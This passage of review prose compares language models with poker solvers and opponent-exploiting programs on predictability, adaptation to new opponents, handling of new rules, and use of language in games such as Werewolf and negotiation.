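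A solver mixes its moves by storing a probability for each one and drawing a random number. Language models tend to choose the move that looks best for the hand they hold, and older ones often follow a fixed plan even when they correctly identify that they should be unpredictable. Neither GTO Wizard AI nor GENSTRAT's equilibrium strategies would exploit this predictability. To measure how much a opponent could gain from it, researchers would need to train a program specifically to beat one language model and see how much it wins. None of these studies did so, so we don't yet know how exploitable the models are in poker.

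A language model might adjust to a new opponent better than a pure solver, which doesn't adjust at all. The fairer comparison is with programs like the one in *Bayes' Bluff*, which revise their estimates after every hand. A language model starts with broad knowledge of how people play, and in rock-paper-scissors Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 found patterns in fewer rounds than people did. But no study has directly tested a language model and a program built to exploit opponents against the same unfamiliar poker players, recording winnings over successive hands. Chen and colleagues came closest, although their trained agent did not adapt and their main results are averages that don't show how quickly any player improved.

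Language models have a clearer advantage when the rules are new. A language model can read a description and start playing, while a CFR program needs the rules in code and a new calculation. That calculation may be quick for a small game, so the practical advantage grows with the size of the game. Knowledge of a familiar game can also hurt a language model's play, as it did for the older models that lost at rock-paper-scissors with the rules reversed. PokerSkill loses some of this flexibility because its tables apply only to two-player hold'em with a particular stack size. None of these studies tested both kinds of player on the same new game with the same amount of computing power.

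The largest difference in what the players can do is in their use of language. The poker solvers described here take only cards and bets as input, so they cannot process a promise, a threat or an accusation. A language model can play Werewolf or haggle over a price with no extra training. This is an advantage over solvers, but not necessarily over every trained program. In Shapira and colleagues' negotiations, a small trained model that used the text of the messages made better forecasts than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the result might differ with human negotiators or a newer general-purpose model.
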